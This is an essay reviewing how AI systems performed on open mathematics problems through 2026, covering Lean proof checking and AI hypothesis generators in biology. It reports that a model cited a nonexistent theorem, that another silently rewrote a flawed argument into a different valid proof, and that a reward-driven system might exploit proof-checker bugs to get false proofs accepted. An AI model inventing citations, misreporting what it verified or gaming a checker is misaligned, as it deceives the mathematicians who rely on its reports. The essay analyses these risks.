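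The estimate of five out of ten was OpenAI's own, and its researchers had helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The company acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

The organisers controlled the second batch much more tightly, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains. They ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June, with one attempt at each problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt. The other three were harnesses written by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls public AI models, often many times, to work on a problem.

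Thirty specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written which. Two or three of them read each proof and chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with a mathematical gap could get minor revisions only if the referee decided that a specialist could be trusted to fill the gap without another review. Referees could not grade a correct proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

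| System | Solutions graded | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 (44%) passed, including five judged essentially flawless. ProofCouncil produced no solution to one problem because of errors at OpenAI's end, and technical faults also damaged some of Momus's work. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On a problem about random partial differential equations, ProofCouncil's proof used a different approach from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All four systems failed on a problem in metric geometry.

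ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $8 to $16 per problem. ProofCouncil, which mostly used the same model, cost $36 to $951, the most expensive being the geometry problem that nobody solved. The extra spending improved the results somewhat. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, and Abouzaid and colleagues found it at least as good on every problem for which it produced a solution.

Checking the proofs cost far more than generating the cheapest ones. The thirty referees met at Harvard for two days, and if all of them worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time to check. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its solutions for about $12 each.

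The wrong proofs were often hard to recognise. Referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". On the geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. On the random equations problem, the same model cited a real result but treated a property that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The organisers thought a non-specialist would have trouble finding that error.

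At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, which would have saved a reader some time checking them. None of the five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was prompted not to stop until it had a complete proof. How often a system offers a wrong proof may therefore depend partly on whether its instructions allow it to give up.

### Repeated attempts on FrontierMath Erdős

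The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are much harder. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems still open on his site, including only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. As in OEIS Open, only a proof or disproof in Lean counts, so referees don't have to spend time on wrong ones.

In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom reported results for five models. Each model had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, proving one for $247 and disproving another for $218. Its other 66 attempts reached the $300 limit. Astra's attempts cost roughly $20,000 in total, or about $10,000 per success. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

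The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it settled three more problems. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, and the largest is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers with this property, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like for large enough sets.

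The repeats also show how much luck is involved in a single attempt:

- Astra settled the two conjectures from the main run every time, in six attempts out of six and four out of four.
- It disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture in two attempts out of four.
- It proved each of the other two in one attempt out of three.
- It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five on each, and settled none of them.

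These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. Luck mattered for three of them. A few more attempts with the same model would probably have changed little for most of the rest, though OpenAI's release the following month suggests that a stronger model could make a difference.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had tried. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so about 9% led to a published result. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

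*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

The average result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses for ordinary requests. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used as much computing, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each family of results it published. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the computing bill for an earlier project, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, much higher, at millions of dollars.

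OpenAI had not checked all the results to the same standard. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in those proofs matched the original problems. The other 58%, about 216 results, had no complete formal proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these could have problems.

The first errors were found within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, which invalidated a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for research at this level.

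Seventeen corrections among 722 manuscripts is 2.4%, far below the 68% of Aletheia's graded answers that experts found flawed ten months earlier. OpenAI's model was much stronger, and the large share of Lean proofs must have helped. But experts graded each of Aletheia's 200 answers, while OpenAI's readers had four days to check hundreds of papers. The 2.4% covers only errors found by then, so the true share of flawed manuscripts is probably higher.

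### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Date | Problems attempted | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Erdős problems | December 2025 | 700 | Experts agreed that it answered the intended question | 1.9%, or 0.7% counting only new solutions |
| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems | 2026 | 353 formal statements | Lean accepted a proof | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second batch | May–June 2026 | 10, by each of four systems | Referees asked for minor revisions at most | 44% of solutions |
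| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 68 | Lean accepted a proof or disproof costing up to $300 | 3% for GPT-6 Astra, 0% for four other models |
| OpenAI's release | October 2026 | About 4,000 | OpenAI published a full or partial result | 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions |

Most of the variation in the last column comes from the choice of problems, so the column doesn't show that AI got much better at mathematics by June and much worse by September. GPT-5.5 settled about a quarter of the OEIS conjectures but none of the FrontierMath Erdős ones, even with six times the budget for each. Its Pro version passed half of the First Proof problems for about $12 each.

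First Proof's problems all had human proofs of eight pages or less, which limited their difficulty. The organisers also set a minimum difficulty. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten in the final set. Without this step, the pass rate might have been higher. Bloom, by contrast, set no upper limit on difficulty. His set includes the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which number theorists have failed to settle for decades, and nobody can be sure it is within reach.

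Bloom's full list lies somewhere between, and he has criticised its use as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. It still attracts a lot of AI work. Jin and colleagues listed 50 claims about open problems from papers with disclosed AI use, and 14 of them concerned Erdős problems. They caution that their list is not a count of the problems AI has solved.

A success rate can depend on whether partial results count. OpenAI counted special cases among its 372 families. First Proof's referees rejected a solution to the geometry problem that went beyond the existing literature because it did not prove what the question asked. Requiring a Lean proof is stricter in one respect, since a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalizing it. Sometimes the model must first prove a standard theorem that the argument depends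 on and Lean's library lacks.

Retries raise the success rate as well. If a system has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three. A company that reports only the best of three attempts will look twice as successful as one that reports the first. For this reason Adamczewski and Bloom kept Astra's two successes under the standard conditions apart from the five it reached with repeated attempts. They also left out a success from the main run, a disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, because it had cost $405. (Astra had no published price when they ran the test, and their stand-in price turned out to be about half the real one.)

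### The number of famous problems resolved

Even a low success rate produces a lot of mathematics when a system can try thousands of problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. In November, during those six months, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude.

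This count avoids one weakness of company announcements, because a problem's fame does not depend on whether an AI company chose to report an attempt on it. It is strong evidence that AI systems now produce true and important results in large numbers. It cannot show how often AI-written proofs are right, because it leaves out the wrong proofs that people or machines wrote for the same 100 problems.

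Most of the AI results are general proofs, which take longer to check than counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, also about a fifth.

### The case for reporting failures

When a single result comes with a certificate, as Alpöge's map does, the number of attempts made doesn't affect whether the result is true. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes a related point about capability, that the best results are enough to prove AI can contribute significantly to research, but not to show how often it does so on problems of real interest.

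The total number of attempts matters more when a proof has no certificate. A reader who knows that two in three proofs from a source have been wrong has good reason to ask for a formal version before spending a week checking the next one. Mathematicians can also learn from failures which kinds of problem are still out of reach, and funders can learn what a solution costs when failed attempts are included.

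Adamczewski and Bloom recount a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI in mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how much they spent, how much mathematicians guided the system, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can tell which are better or when they first became capable of a given result.

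Testing every model on a fixed set of problems with the same budget addresses most of these complaints. But the set becomes less useful as its problems are solved, because the solutions can enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture that was resolved before a model's training ended. First Proof has to find new problems and recruit dozens of referees for each round.

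Companies could also publish more about their own attempts. On 29 September 2026, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI labs to disclose their prompts and how much time and computing each result took. It also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because outsiders cannot use those models to repeat the work. When OpenAI released its manuscripts a week later, it gave the number of problems it had tried and the average computing used per result. But it published the prompts for only ten of the results and said it would keep testing its private models on mathematics.

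## What a machine-checked proof settles

A computer can check the steps of a proof written in Lean, but a mathematician still has to check what the formal statement means. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions about such a proof: whether its steps follow, whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, and whether the result matters. Lean's kernel checks only the steps. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues explain in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), its acceptance shows that one particular formal statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and definitions.

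### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a pair (p, q), where p proves P and q proves Q, and returns (q, p). Lean's kernel works out that (q, p) has type "Q and P", which matches the statement, so it accepts the proof. If the function returned (p, q) instead, the result would have type "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it. The proof of a research theorem is a much larger object of the same kind, and the kernel checks it by applying a fixed set of rules to each part.

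People and AI models usually build these objects with commands called tactics, which search for steps or simplify expressions. Lean assembles the object from the results. A faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produced.

That small proof needs no axioms, but most proofs in research mathematics rely on some, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, uses three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Authors can declare further axioms, including the theorem they want to prove, so readers need to know which axioms a proof uses. A short Lean command lists them.

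Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the statement with a warning, so people can plan a large project before they have proved every part. But a theorem that depends on even one "sorry" has no complete proof. The command that lists the axioms also shows whether a theorem has such a gap.

Formalizing a major proof used to take years. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 (about 74%) of space. The formal version took about 20 years of human labour and ran to about 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

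Checking a proof of that size takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the Fermat code, and he refused to vouch for it until he had seen it compile. His own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### What a second kernel adds

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and the number of reports rose sharply for a short time. On 28 July Lean fixed a bug that would have let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even a false one (Lean, 2026).

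For this reason, Lean's developers recommend exporting a proof and running it through other checkers. One of them, nanoda, is a separate program written in a different programming language and did not have the July bug. If two kernels contain unrelated mistakes, a false proof is very unlikely to pass both by accident.

A second kernel gives less protection against someone who is looking for bugs. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the July flaw, showed that a single proof could exploit both that flaw and an unrelated, since-fixed bug in nanoda. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might try the same thing. Breitner had not seen an AI agent attempt this without being asked.

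Breitner's checker, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. This protects against mistakes in Lean's logic as well as in the code. As of late 2026, there is very little reason to doubt the steps of a proof that several checkers, including con-leche, have accepted.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard's post gives a two-line Lean version that omits "positive" and lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and its negation is easy to prove. An AI system could present that proof, which every kernel would accept, as a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

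Changing the order of two phrases can have a similar effect. Flyspeck, the project that formalized Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, needed a bound on how densely balls can fill a large sphere of radius r. Kallel and El Louadi describe a mismatch that a mathematician named Scharf noticed in 2017. The intended claim was:

There is a number c such that, for every packing and every radius r, the density is at most π/√18 + c/r.

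The version that Hales established was:

For every packing there is a number c such that, for every radius r, the density is at most π/√18 + c/r.

In the intended claim, one value of c works for all packings. If c were 5, no packing's density could exceed π/√18 by more than 0.005 at radius 1,000. In the other version, c might be 5 for one packing and five million for another, so the theorem sets no common limit at any radius.

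The weaker version is still enough for the Kepler conjecture. For any fixed packing, c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, however large c is, so the packing's density cannot exceed π/√18 in the limit. A careful team missed the difference, which would have misled anyone who needed a single c for all packings in another proof.

Sometimes the formal theorem is smaller than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the roughly 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

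### The unit-distance counterexample

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed positive δ. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

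Mathematicians checked this proof by reading it. Kallel and El Louadi write that five of them, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and Timothy Gowers, posted a shorter, human-verified version on the day of the announcement, and contrast this with a later result that was still in dispute after four weeks.

This contrast is overstated. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI had sent the proof privately to mathematicians before the announcement, and nine of them signed the companion paper. They had finished their review by the day of the announcement, but nobody outside the project knows how long it took. OpenAI had also found suitable readers in advance, which avoided the usual wait for someone to take an interest in a new claim.

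### The August results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. The proofs had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms. The files came with a setup for checking them with a second kernel. OpenAI also put the formal statements in separate files so readers could find them without going through the proofs.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much was left to read. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements contained 218 definitions that OpenAI's model had written itself instead of taking them from Mathlib. A result about codes on a sphere needed 60 of these, and one about the difficulty of a lattice problem used 40, including its own versions of a Turing machine and the class NP. A reader had to check that each definition matched the usual meaning. OpenAI recorded the review status as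 "agent-reviewed", which suggests that only AI had checked them before publication.

OpenAI puts the total cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. Kallel and El Louadi took the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, as Willison had. Correcting this lowers the estimated cost per solution, counting failed attempts, from between $40,000 and $200,000 to between $4,000 and $20,000.

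### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results refuted a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. From any infinite group, mathematicians can build an algebra of operators called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups often give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens to a countable group with two special properties:

- The group has infinite conjugacy classes (ICC for short), meaning that every element x except the identity has infinitely many different conjugates gxg⁻¹.
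- The group has Kazhdan's property (T), which roughly means that whenever it acts on a Hilbert space and almost fixes some vector, it fixes some non-zero vector exactly.

OpenAI's model constructed different groups with both properties and the same algebra. In its basic pair, one group has elements of order four and the other has none, so they cannot be the same.

Within a day, a critique appeared online saying that the groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI replied, and other readers found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory. People began to ask whether an AI had written the critique and whether its author's institution existed. Some asked language models which side was right. On 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi still called the dispute unresolved.

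The dispute seems to have faded without a formal verdict, but the conjecture is false. In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) gives a different counterexample, found independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and proves that its groups are ICC. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T) and explains that both constructions use the same mechanism. The reference site MathWorld now cites OpenAI's groups as the answer to a related question about how many groups can share an algebra.

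The kernel had already ruled out the alleged error in the Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement can fail to match a question, and they put this dispute in a category for conditions that the proof meets only "by construction". But they also say that the formal theorem states the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. The objection was that OpenAI's lemmas about conjugacy classes did not apply to the groups it had built. If that were true of the Lean proof, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it. The critique could still be right about the groups described in the paper if they differ from those in the Lean code, but that would be a fault in the paper, and the formal counterexample would stand.

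The other 20 or so definitions in the Connes file did need an expert. Kallel and El Louadi point to the definition of property (T). Lean sorts types into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and this definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Property (T) should apply to every Hilbert space, so the formal condition might be too weak.

For a countable group, a formal definition that covers only spaces in the group's own universe is no weaker than one that covers spaces in every universe. Suppose the group acts on a space in a higher universe and almost fixes a vector. The group moves that vector to only countably many places, and the closed subspace they span has an exact copy in the group's own universe. By the formal definition, the group fixes a non-zero vector in the copy, so it also fixes one in the original space. Someone has to know that this short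 argument is needed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's users certified it the next day.

The people who checked the proof confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the steps. Sutherland (2026) lists the running times in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, and Con-leche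 accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

The statement itself took no time to check because experts had already checked it. The Mathlib version is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes the negative even numbers because they are known zeros, and 1 because zeta has no value there but a Lean function must return something. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof.

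Nobody had to read the argument. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that no human has read its 17 million lines, and that Alpöge estimates a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages.

| | Unit distance, May | Connes's conjecture, August | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to read | The whole argument | 223 lines, with 22 local definitions | One definition from Mathlib |
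| Who had read it before the announcement | Mathematicians whom OpenAI had asked | AI agents, according to OpenAI's records | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Time from announcement to agreement | None, after private reading of unknown length | More than four weeks | One day |

### Why the Riemann proof was certified so quickly

The speed was possible partly because the statement was short and used library definitions. Otherwise, the community could have checked the steps within a day but not said what they proved. By contrast, the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof that same month of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the exceptional groups on the list, so the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that he had not met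 anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

Buzzard thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. The proof is therefore good protection against omissions, but it would not catch a definition that lets in extra groups, because adding to the list only makes the theorem easier to prove.

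Other things helped with the Riemann proof. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, so dozens of people with large computers set aside other work for it. Breitner had only just created con-leche, and Buzzard had published his four tests eight days earlier.

The Connes dispute is also poor evidence that local definitions cause delay, because the critique attacked a condition that OpenAI's file defined in the standard way. It seems that no qualified person was willing to read 223 lines and say publicly that the definition was standard. Comparing the August results with one another is a fairer test. The statements about Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups each needed only three local definitions, so if definitions are the obstacle, experts should have accepted those results much sooner than the one that needed 60.

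### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in formal language, a machine-checked proof of it doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a suitable force acts on it, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". That is a fair description of the theorem if its formal statement is faithful, but the guarantee does not extend to every argument in the paper.

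Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a small example to show that a model can turn a wrong argument into a valid Lean proof. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but this product is −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model silently switched to the right factors and produced a valid proof.

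They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both versions add up contributions from pairs of whole numbers, one pair for each frequency of a wave. The contribution at distance k from the origin is proportional to 1/k³ in the paper and 1/k⁴ in Lean. The number of pairs near distance k is roughly proportional to k, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/k² and 1/k³, which are both finite. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks right, but the Lean proof does not confirm it. The paper and the Lean proof also use different formulas and methods to bound the effect of pressure.

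Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not say it contains an error. Their reason is that an AI that only has to produce an accepted Lean proof is free to repair or replace the paper's argument. Mathematicians often reuse lemmas from other papers, so the written argument matters even when the main theorem is certain. But their suggestion that a Lean proof may give no confidence in the written one goes too far, because the Lean proof at least rules out the worst possibility, that the paper argues for a false theorem.

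They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop. No program can make that prediction for every case. Human translators have no known way around this limit either. The result covers all possible texts, including ones built to be as hard as possible, so it does not show how often an AI would misread an ordinary paper.

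### What AI agents choose to work on

A subtly wrong definition is harder to find than a "sorry" because nothing in the code marks it. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied what agents work on when nobody tells them what to do. They took nine large Lean projects by human teams, with more than 6,000 saved changes. For each change, they gave an AI agent the project as it stood just before, told it to take the next step, and compared its edits with what the humans had done.

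In Lean projects, "definition" here includes lemmas and theorems. Claude Opus 4.6 made 92% of its edits to existing definitions in those that contained a "sorry", compared with 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% for GPT-5.2's coding agent and 19% for people. People also made smaller changes, with a median of 20 characters against 84 to 150 for the agents, and deleted at least eight times as many definitions. They did more of their work in the middle of a proof, where many results depend on one another.

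Gyevnár and DeDeo acknowledge that the instruction was vague and that filling marked gaps is a reasonable way to follow it. The models were also several months old by November. The study did not test whether agents leave wrong definitions in place, but it suggests that a team should explicitly ask for a review of the definitions, because an agent told only to make progress will probably spend its time on the gaps.

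### Who can judge a formal statement

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever take over checking that a statement is faithful. They draw on the philosopher James Fetzer, who joined a debate about program verification in 1988. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that people trust theorems because other people read and use them. Fetzer argued that formal proofs connect formal objects only to each other, so a proof that a program meets its specification cannot show that a physical computer will behave as the specification describes.

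A proof cannot show that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q, because it can only compare S with another formal statement. You would first have to write Q formally, as S′, and then you would need to know whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the problem you started with. This regress ends only when somebody judges that a formal statement says what mathematicians meant.

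This shows that no proof can fully certify that a Lean statement is faithful to the original question. A language model can read both and give an opinion without proving anything, just as a person does, and the regress applies equally to both judges. Kallel and El Louadi's conclusion that the final judgement must be human therefore does not follow. We would need experiments to find out whether people or models are more often right.

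Their best reply is that the meaning of a question depends on how mathematicians use it in papers, seminars and examples. People do set the standard here, and the best way to test an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with those of specialists. The specialists only need to grade a sample, including some statements with deliberate mistakes, to show how many mistakes the AI catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

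The evidence so far is thin. GPT-6 Astra took less than three and a half minutes to find the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives in a proof that few people could read. But Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma they were worried about, so this is weak evidence of what it would find unprompted, or how often it would object to a correct translation. An AI's translation of one OEIS conjecture wrongly allowed n to be zero, and testing the sequence's opening terms did not reveal the error. People make such mistakes too, as Flyspeck shows.

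Machines can also make the judgement easier. A program can try small cases, which would have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem at once. An author can prove in Lean that a local definition is equivalent to the one in Mathlib, so readers can ignore the local one. The argument about property (T) and universes could also be proved in Lean. Someone still has to judge the remaining definitions, but there are fewer of them, and more people know them well.

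Kallel and El Louadi also say that formal proofs are taking less work to produce, while nothing is driving the work of an expert reading towards zero. They recommend using library definitions wherever possible, since this leaves experts much less to check. Experts need to check a library definition only once, and everyone can use it afterwards. By October 2026 the Mathlib library had more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors. Where it lacks the necessary definitions, writing a formal statement can still take a lot of work. In November, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof.

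## AI-proposed hypotheses in the experimental sciences

AI systems can now write hypotheses about drugs and diseases within hours or days. A proof assistant's kernel can't check these hypotheses, and testing one by experiment still takes from a few weeks to more than a decade.

Machines proposed hypotheses long before language models did. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with its own laboratory equipment and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Systems built on language models can work on a much wider range of subjects, but most of them leave the experiments to people.

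### From a research goal to a ranked list

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a good example of how the newer systems work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The work went through five steps:

1. Given the name of the disease, Robin wrote general questions about it, and a literature-search agent answered them from 151 papers.
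2. Robin proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. An AI judge ranked them and put phagocytosis at the top. This is the process by which cells behind the retina swallow and clear away debris.
3. After a search of about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis, and a second search agent wrote a report on each.
4. The AI judge compared the drugs two at a time and ranked them.
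5. People tested drugs from the top of the list. A data-analysis agent called Finch worked out the results, and Robin used them to suggest a follow-up experiment and more drugs.

The ranking step combines many pairwise comparisons into one list. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and Robin's judge compared 300 of them, chosen at random. A standard statistical model then assigned each drug a strength s, so that drug A should beat drug B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). For example, a drug of strength 3 should beat a drug of strength 1 three times out of four.

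Google's Co-Scientist puts much more effort into revision. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini model. One writes hypotheses, one reviews them, one runs a tournament between them and one improves the winners. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points under Elo, the rating system used in chess, and gains or loses points as it wins or loses simulated debates. A revised version enters as a new competitor and doesn't replace the original, so a bad revision does no harm unless the judge mistakes it for an improvement.

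The reviewing agent needs access to the literature to judge whether an idea is new. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that other scientists had already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset as well as a research goal. In each cycle it runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses and adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to plan the next cycle. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code.

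A high place on any of these lists means that a language model preferred the hypothesis. Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose the longer it ran, but those ratings came from its own tournament. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. The average across all four systems must be 2.5, so its lead was small.

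Robin's judge agreed with experts fairly well. On average, 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. It was also more consistent, repeating its choice 88% of the time when shown the same pair again, compared with 61% for the experts. But the judge could still be wrong despite its consistency and its agreement with the experts, because they didn't know which drugs would work either.

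### Tests in cells

In their main test of Co-Scientist, Gottweis and colleagues gave the system 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. They then concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked candidates to test in the laboratory.

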